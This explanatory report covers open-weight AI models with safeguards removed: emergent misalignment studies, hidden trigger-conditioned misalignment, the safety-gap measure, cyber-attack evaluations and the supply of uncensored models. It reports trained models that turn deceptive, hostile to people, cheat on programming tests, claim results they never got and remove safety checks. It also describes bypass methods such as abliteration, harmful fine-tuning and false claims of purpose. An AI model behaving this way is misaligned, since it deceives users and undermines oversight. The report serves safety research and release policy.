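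Emergent misalignment is also largely separate from the loss of refusals. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately on 3,202 test items. They left out items on the same subject as the training. In the table, 0 means training changed nothing and 1 means the behaviour became as common as it could be. The overall score averages all eight behaviours, three of which the table shows.

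| Model | Overall | Dangerous content | Deception | Anti-human sentiment | Change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.643 | 0.641 | 0.462 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.275 | 0.446 | 0.354 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.172 | 0.408 | 0.235 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.083 | 0.587 | 0.241 | +2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.105 | 0.583 | 0.254 | +3.8 |
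| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.088 | 0.334 | 0.244 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.032 | 0.425 | 0.066 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

Both Gemma 3 models refused slightly more often after the training, yet became more deceptive and more hostile to people. Counting only refusals would have made them look slightly safer. The refusal figures are averages, so they may hide larger changes on particular kinds of request. Some of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, since it did almost seven points worse on tests of capability. Qwen3.8's near-zero score may be due to its unusual architecture, much of which the training method left untouched.

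Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment through personas. A model trained on vast amounts of text learns to imitate many kinds of character, including nasty ones. Strengthening such a character is an easy way for the model to get better at giving bad advice, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. To test this, Wang's team separated GPT-4o's internal activity into features and found one that was most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Turning up this "toxic persona" feature made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed misbehaviour in the misaligned versions. Some reasoning models wrote about taking on a "bad boy" persona. In another experiment, with Qwen2.5 14B, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing parameters tied to harmful output made the misaligned model's answers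 substantially better.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. The researchers measured how close 822 test questions were to the bad training data in the original model's internal activity, and then how nasty the trained model's answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer questions got nastier answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and nastiness. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Changing the training data from advice to code, or the reverse, while keeping the content cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. These results are hard to reconcile with a complete change of character, though a persona that appears mainly in familiar settings would fit them quite well.

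Researchers also disagree about how easily the effect appears. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their runs. The misalignment came late in training, and stopping early usually avoided it while keeping most of the coding skill. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, reports misalignment rates of 9.5% to 23.5% in three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters after training on bad medical advice. Training on bad advice seems to cause misalignment more readily than training on bad code, and the studies also used different questions. Details as minor as answer length matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), it largely determined whether a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once.

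Few of these models meet the strict definition of indifference, since they usually give decent answers even when a harmful one would do. Some of their bad answers are also plainly malicious rather than careless about harm. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tests, and these came closer to pure indifference. They gave no misaligned answers on the standard questions, but they were more likely than models that hadn't learned to cheat to claim results they couldn't have obtained, and to remove safety checks when that helped them reach a target. Questions designed to reveal malice won't detect a model like this, because it chooses harmful means only because they work.

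### Misalignment behind a trigger

In April 2026 Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can pass the standard questions and still misbehave in settings that resemble its bad training, which they call conditional misalignment. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then tried to repair them with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They asked each repaired model the eight standard questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to write the answer as Python text. The instruction asked for nothing harmful, but it resembled the format of the insecure code training data.

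After training on 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the Python instruction, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times higher, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o had a rate of zero, so the repair removed nearly all of the misalignment but not all of it.

Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training left much more misalignment. When insecure code made up a fifth of the mixture, both models looked aligned on the ordinary questions, but the Python instruction raised misalignment to 22.3% in GPT-4o and 31.2% in GPT-4.1. In a similar experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this mixture gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7%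 of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The behaviour can stay hidden even when the training data contains no good examples. Saxena trained models only on harmful medical answers, each with a formatting instruction. The models then gave misaligned answers to general questions 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with that instruction, and at most 1% of the time without it. The behaviour was less well hidden for financial advice, where one model gave misaligned answers 16% of the time without the instruction.

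Dubiński and colleagues also tested the control models, which had learned to write insecure code on request, using questions worded like the classroom requests in the training data. GPT-4.1's misalignment rose from almost nothing to 7.1%, while GPT-4o's reached only 0.3%. Training a model to comply with such requests can evidently also cause some harmful behavior that nobody requested, depending on the model.

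Anyone who wants to check a modified model from the internet faces the same difficulty, usually without knowing what its maker trained it on. Normal answers to standard questions don't prove that only the model's refusals were removed. The triggers can be everyday features of a task, so a user might set one off by accident. The risk may be greater when the model works as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study by researchers at Anthropic in which safety training removed misbehaviour from chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tests.

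### The "evil twin" argument

One might object that it hardly matters in practice whether a model with its safeguards removed has some leftover regard for harm, since it will serve any purpose its user has. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, removed the safeguards from several leading models by fine-tuning. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) argues that a bad actor can do this to create a model's "evil twin", which is equally capable but has "no ethical or legal bounds". *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that companies and policymakers should treat releasing any model that others can fine-tune as releasing its evil twin too.

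This is mostly right for a user who is set on causing harm. Someone who wants working malware gains nothing from a model that recognises it as malware, and can ignore any warning that comes with it. A developer deciding whether to release a model should therefore assume that its refusals will fail, and judge the model by what it could do without them.

But the argument assumes that the harm starts with the user. Neither the person who asked the helpful-only GPT-4o about a problem in their life nor the one who was bored on a fishing trip had a harmful purpose. Whether anyone gets hurt in such cases depends on the model's own tendencies. The same is true when a user gives an agent a harmless goal and lets it choose the method. Even a criminal may want only money, and an indifferent agent might hurt people the criminal would have left alone. Murphy and colleagues mention that harmful behaviour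 could also arise by accident, although their argument focuses on misuse. The name "evil twin" blurs the difference between misuse and harm that starts with the model, because a model that will do anything for an evil user may still be harmless when other people use it.

### How common indifferent models are

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many publicly downloadable models are indifferent to harm. People who publish modified models usually advertise how rarely the models refuse requests, but refusal rates don't measure indifference. Studies of emergent misalignment mostly test models that researchers trained for those studies.

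Broad misalignment probably doesn't often arise by accident, at least in a form that the standard questions can detect. Wang and colleagues saw even mild misalignment on those questions only when bad data made up a large share of the training data, about 25% for health advice and 75% for code. When they trained GPT-4o on real human writing, including faulty code and wrong answers to maths problems, less than 1% of its answers were misaligned as long as it remained coherent. Models deliberately trained on harmful answers or cruel characters are more likely to be broadly misaligned, but nobody seems to have tested a representative sample of them.

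## How much does removing safeguards add to what a malicious user can do?

Someone who already intends harm needs a model that gives good help, whether or not the model has harmful tendencies of its own. Removing a model's refusals gives that person something new only if the original model would have refused, the modified model's answer is good enough to use, and nothing else available would have served as well. Researchers have measured refusals much more often than the quality of the answers or of the alternatives.

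### Compliance multiplied by knowledge

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine compliance and capability in one number. They work at FAR.AI, the organisation behind the "evil twin" argument. They call the number a model's effective dangerous capabilities, and estimate it as a product:

effective dangerous capabilities = accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × compliance with dangerous requests

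The safety gap is the modified model's score minus the original's.

The researchers measured accuracy using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. To measure compliance, the researchers used a separate set of 1,111 open-ended requests, written by a language model, for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. An automated judge decided whether each answer complied. The researchers would have preferred a single test with realistic dangerous questions and answers checked by experts, but they knew of none, and publishing one would carry security risks.

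Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model tested, answered 85% of the biology knowledge questions correctly and complied with 3% of the dangerous biology requests. After it was trained on a small set of harmful requests paired with compliant answers, its accuracy stayed at 85%, but its compliance rose to 80%.

- Before: 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.03
- After: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- Safety gap: 0.68 − 0.03 = 0.65

The training did not change the model's knowledge of biology, so the whole gap comes from compliance. The last column of this table shows the results of the same calculation for five Llama models.

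| Model | Accuracy after removal | Compliance before | Compliance after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |

The gap between the modified and original models' scores generally grows with model size because the modified models' scores rise, while most of the originals refuse nearly everything and so score close to zero. Greater knowledge accounts for a little over half of that rise, and greater compliance accounts for the rest. The training raised compliance to 58% in the smallest model and 80% in the largest. Abliteration produced nearly full compliance in the 8B and 70B models, so only knowledge could still increase between those two.

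The 70B model breaks the pattern, with a smaller gap than the 8B model. It had more knowledge, but the original already complied with 18% of the dangerous requests, so there was less refusal to remove. The effect was more extreme in Qwen2.5 0.5B, the smallest model tested from the other family, which complied with 74% of the biology requests as released. After the harmful training, it complied with only 51% and had slightly less knowledge. Its safety gap was therefore negative, meaning that the training made it less useful for causing harm.

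Testing models only with their safeguards in place would hide how risk grows with model size. Among the unmodified Llama models, effective dangerous capabilities stayed roughly flat as size increased, because most of the larger models refused about as reliably as the small ones. A developer who saw only those results would conclude that a model with 405 billion parameters was about as safe to release as one with a billion. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no published evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

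The measure overstates what weak models can do, because each knowledge question has four possible answers and a model that knows nothing will get about a quarter of them right by guessing. If it also complied with every request, it would score 0.25, even though it couldn't help anyone. The usual correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, and estimates the share it knows as (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75. This lowers the safety gap from 0.65 to 0.62 for the 405B model, and from 0.32 to 0.24 for the 1B model. Guessing therefore inflates the safety gap, and makes it appear to grow less with model size than it probably does.

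Multiplying a model's average accuracy by its average compliance rate can also mislead when the two are measured on different questions. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of a set of dangerous requests and complies with half of the requests. The product is 0.25, but the share it both knows and answers could be anywhere from zero to one half, depending on how much the two halves overlap. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. Picking the right answer from four is also much easier than writing a long procedure without a serious mistake.

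The method of removing safeguards also affects answer quality. After the harmful training, the quality score on ordinary trivia questions fell from 0.80 to 0.58 for the 1B model and from 0.97 to 0.92 for the 405B model. Abliteration left these scores almost unchanged in the models where the researchers could apply it. The safety gap does not reflect these losses because a garbled compliant answer counts the same as a clear one.

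### What a compliant answer is worth

In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (November 2026) tested how often answers that aren't refusals are harmful. Young applied several forms of abliteration to ten open-weight models, producing 42 modified versions, and gave each version 972 harmful requests. One classifier identified refusals and another judged whether answers were harmful. Among the 32 larger versions, the second classifier judged 75.1% of the answers that weren't refusals to be harmful. Counting all of these answers as successful misuse would therefore include about a quarter that the classifier didn't consider harmful.

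Even the 75.1% doesn't measure useful help, because a harmfulness classifier doesn't run the code or try the procedure. Across all 42 versions, the study's length limit cut off about two thirds of the answers that weren't refusals, so the classifier often had only the beginning to judge. No human checked the labels. The refusal rate also depends on how it is measured. When Young counted typical refusal phrases near the start of each answer, the rate differed from the classifier's by an average of seven percentage points across the modified models, higher for some and lower for others.

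The edits often failed to remove refusals. The original Gemma 4 31B refused 89.3% of the harmful requests, and its edited versions refused between 0.6% and 90.1%, depending on the method. When Young repeated every automated search for an edit on two smaller models with a different random starting point, the refusal rates changed by up to 25 percentage points. Someone who tries one method once may therefore end up with a model that refuses about as much as before. This mainly stops people who give up easily, because others can try again or download a version somebody else has made. Four of the eight public versions that Young tested refused less than Young's best version.

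Removing refusals can also raise compliance a lot while adding little ability. Young cites an experiment in which an edit increased unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, abliterated coding models agreed to insert security holes into programs, but their success rate depended on their size.

Tests of terrorist misuse show a similar difference between answering a request and helping the user. In a 2026 pilot, the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism that the organisation had listed. Testers wrote each request in three versions, in which the user stated a harmful purpose, stated no particular purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. They asked each version once, without a jailbreak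 or a follow-up.

The models refused outright 57% of the time. Another 15% of the time, they began with a refusal or warning but then gave the full answer, which a quick count of refusals could miss. Around a third of all responses gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack, beyond what an ordinary search would find. If none of the outright refusals helped, roughly three quarters of the other responses did.

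With their safeguards in place, the models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two thirds of requests about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and running autonomous operations. Developers seem to have trained refusals mainly on the subjects people most readily associate with terrorism, and less on the everyday work of a terrorist group. Removing safeguards could therefore increase compliance less on those neglected subjects, because the models already complied with most of the requests.

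Two of the 27 models had been modified to remove their safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, with the technical content unchanged. A malicious user can therefore get some of the benefit of removing safeguards by lying about their purpose, without modifying the model. It's hard to tell how much, because the 17% and 42% are averages over different models, and two modified models are too few to represent modified models in general.

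The pilot probably underestimates what a persistent user could get, since it allowed one attempt and no follow-up messages. Also, its figures for the modified models are compliance rates, so they don't show whether those models gave better help than an intact model would give someone with a plausible story.

### Marginal risk and the choice of comparison

A modified model can give excellent help and still add little danger if an equally good source is close at hand. That is why the danger has to be judged as marginal risk, against what people could already do. For one person considering one harmful task, the uplift from refusal removal is a subtraction:

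uplift from removal = help from the modified model − help from the best alternative

A malicious user's alternatives to a model with its safeguards removed include books, search engines, other open-weight models, and closed models whose safeguards someone has learned to bypass. They also include the same model with its refusals intact, if a false story or a jailbreak is enough to make it answer. This last alternative is easy to forget, and a comparison that omits it attributes all the help the model can give to the removal of its refusals.

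Releasing a model and later removing its refusals have separate marginal risks. If a developer releases a powerful model with weak refusals, the release adds nearly all of the danger and removing the refusals adds very little. If the refusals are strong, removing them adds more of the danger, although the developer could have foreseen the removal.

OpenAI applied this kind of comparison to gpt-oss-120b before releasing the weights in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, then to be as capable as possible at hacking challenges and at tasks related to creating biological threats. They called this malicious fine-tuning. The second step was meant to show how capable a skilled, well-funded attacker could make the model, beyond what an ordinary user could get from it with only the refusals removed.

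The resulting model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't add substantially to the capabilities already available. OpenAI counted these results in favour of release. METR, an independent evaluator, and other outside experts reviewed the method beforehand, and OpenAI acted on some of their recommendations.

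Falling short of o3 shows that gpt-oss was some way behind the best models, but a malicious person could use o3 only through OpenAI's service, with its monitoring and filters. The comparison with other open-weight models is closer to marginal risk, because an attacker could already run those without any such controls. However, it goes out of date faster. By late 2026, several open-weight models were far more capable than gpt-oss, so its release adds little now, whatever it added at the time, though the method of comparison is still useful.

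### GLM-5.3 and the Kimi models

Cyber attacks are the best-measured case, because testers can check whether an attack on a simulated target works. Anthropic's researchers ran GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2, released only months before GLM-5.3, scored zero on those tasks.

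Vonk also describes a more open-ended test. One of the researchers had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, and spent less than an hour of their own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A benchmark of known flaws can't measure this kind of work, and attackers prefer flaws that nobody else knows about.

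Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave access only to selected defenders. Those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues, who did the GLM-5.3 analysis. Since attackers couldn't have used Mythos Preview instead, GLM-5.3 should be compared with models they could already run, such as GLM-5.2, and it was a large improvement on those. Defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, so its effect on harm depends on whether attackers or defenders make faster use of it.

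They attribute the added danger largely to "lax safeguards", and write that the simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. But where a simple technique already works 64% of the time, removing refusals can raise compliance by at most 36 percentage points, and where it works every time, removal adds nothing. The main gain may be convenience, because a modified model doesn't need a workaround for each new task. Vonk puts the cost of taking off GLM-5.3's "brakes" at about $1,200, which an organised criminal group could easily afford but which would deter some bored teenagers.

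The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, found the same weakness in Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They tested it together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the tests, so there were no refusals to remove on these tasks.

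Kimi K3's limited ability protected against misuse more than its safeguards did. On ExploitBench, which gives credit for progress towards a full attack, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The institutes also tested the models in a cyber range, a simulated company network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. This one had about 20 machines, and the attack required 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table shows how far the models got on average.

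| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network was an easy target in some ways, since it had no active defenders and contained an attack path its designers had deliberately included. Each attempt also began with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain first. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so their scores don't measure what a malicious customer could get from them.

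Limited ability provides much less protection against misuse of Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot released the model in October 2026 and published its weights in November. In December, the UK's AISI tested it against Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it is the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. Mythos 5 dates from June and represents the best closed models of that time, but Anthropic now has a more capable model.

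The easiest of the new ranges imitates a small company that follows basic security advice, with live antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled, according to Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi succeeded once on a harder version, and neither model completed the hardest range. With so few attempts, the results don't show that Kimi is better, but they make a large difference in Mythos 5's favour unlikely. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

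Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released, refused none of the tasks, so AISI didn't have to modify or jailbreak it. Faisal notes that Mythos 5 was tested with its safeguards disabled. The comparison therefore measures ability fairly, but it understates the difference for a malicious user, who can download Kimi but can't obtain Mythos 5 without its safeguards.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, though a few lines of text were enough to bypass its refusals. The result probably differs from AISI's because the requests were different. AISI gave the model technical tasks inside a test network, which resemble a security professional's work, whereas the direct requests openly asked for help with an attack. A claim about whether a model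 refuses harmful requests is therefore incomplete without a description of the requests.

Each of these open-weight models was a fairly modest advance on the one before, so it is easy to underrate their combined progress. GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks after Kimi K3, and Kimi K3.1 Pro about two months after that. A developer who compares each new model only with the latest open-weight rival can accurately report a small marginal risk every time. But in June 2026 the strongest open-weight model got about a third of the way through the older range, and by November anyone could download one that sometimes completed attacks on better-defended networks. AISI's estimate of the lag between open and closed models has broadly held over this period, so freely available models have become more capable as the frontier has advanced.

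### Would a search engine do?

An old objection to concern about these models is that dangerous information was on the internet before chatbots. Instructions for making weapons are in libraries and on forums, and a motivated person could find them with a search engine. If so, a model that repeats them adds nothing to what a malicious user can do, even if it never refuses.

Many individual facts are already available online, as the objection says, so a test that counts every compliant answer as dangerous will overstate the risk. To measure what the models add, Tech Against Terrorism had an AI agent run the equivalent web searches for each request, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded how far the model's answer went beyond it. On weapons, including explosives and chemical and biological agents, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that exceeded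 what the searches found. Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

Each model answered about 90 requests, so "at least one" is an easy standard to meet. A better reason to doubt the objection is that about a third of responses across the whole pilot beat the search results. But that figure depends on how good the searches were. A patient person with technical training might find more in a month than an agent does in a short session. The model would then add speed rather than new knowledge, though speed can still determine whether an amateur in a hurry succeeds.

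Unlike a list of search results, a model can also put scattered facts together, adapt them to the materials someone has, and find the mistake in a failed attempt. It may encourage a lonely person who is planning violence, and small encouragements can add up over a long conversation even if no single answer contains secret information. Comparing a model with a search engine one answer at a time misses these effects.

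The objection that the information is already public is weakest for agents. GLM-5.3 produced a working browser attack in a day with an hour of human attention. Anyone could already read about browser flaws, but reading alone didn't give them an attack that quickly or with so little work. When a model carries out the task itself, the fair comparison is with hiring a skilled person. Hiring a criminal hacker costs more than the $42 spent on this attack, and it means another person knows about the crime.

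A modified model running on someone's own computer is also more private than a search engine. A search engine can keep records of searches, which investigators can request. The local model keeps no record that anyone else can see, so it may be worth using even for information that is easy to find.

The terrorism researchers Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient rather than transforming what they do, and that terrorists have tended to prefer cheap, simple and familiar technology. Their argument is a good reason not to infer a wave of attacks from benchmark scores, but a weaker reason to ignore modified models, because the smaller ones are becoming cheap, simple and familiar. Physical attacks also require materials, space, practice and nerve, which a model doesn't supply. Where those are the main obstacles, even a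 model that complies with every request may change little. Real plots and crimes are better evidence than any benchmark of how much difference such a model makes.

### Where removal adds most

Removing a model's refusals helps a malicious user most when the model is very capable, it refuses reliably, and attackers in that field have few good substitutes for it. Each model tested so far falls short on at least one of these conditions.

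Removing safeguards from a small model such as Llama 3.2 1B adds little because the model, though good at refusing, lacks the knowledge to help much. Kimi K3.1 Pro is highly capable at cyber attacks, but it refused nothing in AISI's tests, so removing its refusals would not have improved those results. Llama 3.1 405B has a safety gap of 0.65 in biology, which will not change over time. But its marginal risk has been shrinking since its release, as people have published better models that anyone can modify.

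The worst case would be the first open-weight model that could guide an amateur through a serious biological attack and whose refusals withstood jailbreaks and lies about the user's purpose. Most malicious users would get no help from it until someone altered its parameters to remove those refusals. They would then have better help than any search engine, older open-weight model or well-guarded closed model could give them. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a little like this because it refuses direct requests about biological weapons, but its refusals are too easy to get around for removing them to add as much.

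How long such a situation lasts depends on competing models. When AISI measured the lag in July 2026, it tested both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, because each had been a candidate for the most capable open-weight model in cyber when it was released. If two such models are about equally capable, removing one's refusals adds little for an attacker who can use the other, provided the other's refusals are weak or already removed. An attacker would have no such substitute for a model that was a year ahead of every other open-weight model in a dangerous field.

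A large safety gap isn't evidence that a developer behaved badly, because good refusals increase the gap by lowering the original model's score. Those refusals also stop people who won't bother to modify the model. A developer could reduce the gap to zero by not training the model to refuse at all, but everyone would be worse off. To decide whether to release the weights, a developer needs the modified model's score in the most dangerous fields and the scores of the best substitutes an attacker could already run.

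## Who makes, spreads and uses models with safeguards removed?

Someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse requests rarely has to make one, because thousands are free to download from Hugging Face. They come from about a thousand accounts. Other people repackage them to run on ordinary computers, and programmers build applications on top of them. Researchers can track the models up to the point of download, but mostly can't see what people do with them afterwards.

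### Three counts of the supply

The most detailed survey is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched Hugging Face for repositories, the pages that hold a model's files, using 55 terms in several languages. It also went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 sorted these by type and rejected 30% as false hits.

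Of the 12,360 that remained, 3,471 were originals, meaning someone had deliberately changed the model's safety behaviour. Another 8,164 were compressed copies of such models. Compression stores each parameter less precisely, so the model needs less memory and can run on a laptop. The rest were either blends of several models or training data for removing safeguards.

Two earlier studies arrived at different totals:

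| Study | Collected up to | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, compressed copies, blends and training data | 12,360 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories with words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" in their names, tags or descriptions | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models that seemed to lack safeguards, judging by their descriptions and by related models and data | 11,598 |

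In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced which models people had built from which others, and what data they used. About three quarters of the models they found are compressed copies. Excluding those leaves 2,951, fairly close to the number of originals 10a Labs found, although the two studies cover different periods.

Lin and colleagues also included models that had no safeguards to remove. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on their list are original releases by Mistral or the research group EleutherAI, and these seven account for roughly 40% of all recorded downloads. The download figures therefore don't reliably measure demand for models with refusals removed.

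*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) used a simpler keyword search, which also picks up models made for role-play that may never have had their refusals removed. The 8,608 repositories it found had 43.1 million downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. 10a Labs quotes 74.1% instead of 80.0%, a figure from an earlier version of the paper.

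### The makers

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had made modified models. Most (61%) had published only one, and 22 accounts had made 31% of the originals. Sokhansanj thinks most of the makers are individuals or small teams. Some modify models for political reasons. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, whose tool removes refusals automatically, told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful "will lock in power structures forever".

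Before Weidmann released the tool in late 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of how models work internally. People published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Over those four and a half months, the number of makers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

The tool accounts for a little over half of the new output. The remaining 150 or so models a month are still well above the earlier rate, so automation may not fully explain the increase. But a fifth of all originals have no indication of the method used, and some of their makers may have used the tool without saying so.

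Weidmann himself gave higher figures in May 2026, saying that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads (The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

Most makers start with whatever good models are available. Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since been a little under half. 10a Labs attributes the rise to the wide availability of Alibaba's Qwen models rather than to any preference for Chinese ones. The most common size is three to eight billion parameters, which suits home computers. Small models also contain less knowledge, so a count of repositories overstates how much dangerous help is available.

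### Why copies outlast a takedown

Only 24% of the makers of these models also publish compressed copies, and three accounts produced 52% of all the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. The largest of the three has published 2,905 of them and takes requests from the public. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and uncensored ones are incidental to its work.

Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but those by popular makers have many more. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies remain in other people's accounts and in the library of Ollama, a program that makes it easy to run models at home.

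Lin and colleagues also found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other platforms, mainly OpenCSG and ModelScope. ModelScope had 1,670 of them, although Sokhansanj says the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there.

Hugging Face has since removed one of the three largest repackaging accounts, which had published 936 copies. 10a Labs writes that these models are still available as copies elsewhere, but doesn't report how many are. Removing the account may still have made some of them harder to find. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep his tool available in case platforms take down abliterated models.

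### Services that sell access

People who don't want to run a model themselves can pay someone else to do it. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 AI models, commissioned a version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. It sells another uncensored model for 20 cents per million input tokens. The company also published the commissioned model's weights, and hobbyists have since made 73 repackaged versions, so commercial and amateur supply are hard to separate.

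Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that used uncensored open-weight models, often alongside ordinary models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some offered more than one service. About 70% charged a subscription or sold credits. One role-play site had over 14,000 active users and charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month. It had renamed its models, which hid that they were free to download.

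Large hosting services seem to offer few models with safeguards removed. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many providers.

Criminals also sell each other access to these models. GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, describes a market for "dark" models that come without guardrails or with illegal uses built in. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings related to uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, including WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. Its seller claimed it ran on GPT-J-6B. EleutherAI published GPT-J-6B without training it to refuse requests, so if the claim is true, WormGPT's makers had no refusals to remove. The other listings included advice on building a similar chatbot at home for free.

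### What the applications are for

10a Labs searched GitHub, where programmers share code, to see what people build with these models. It found 1,643 applications that used an uncensored model, recommended one or selected one by default. General chatbots made up 37% of them, while security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each.

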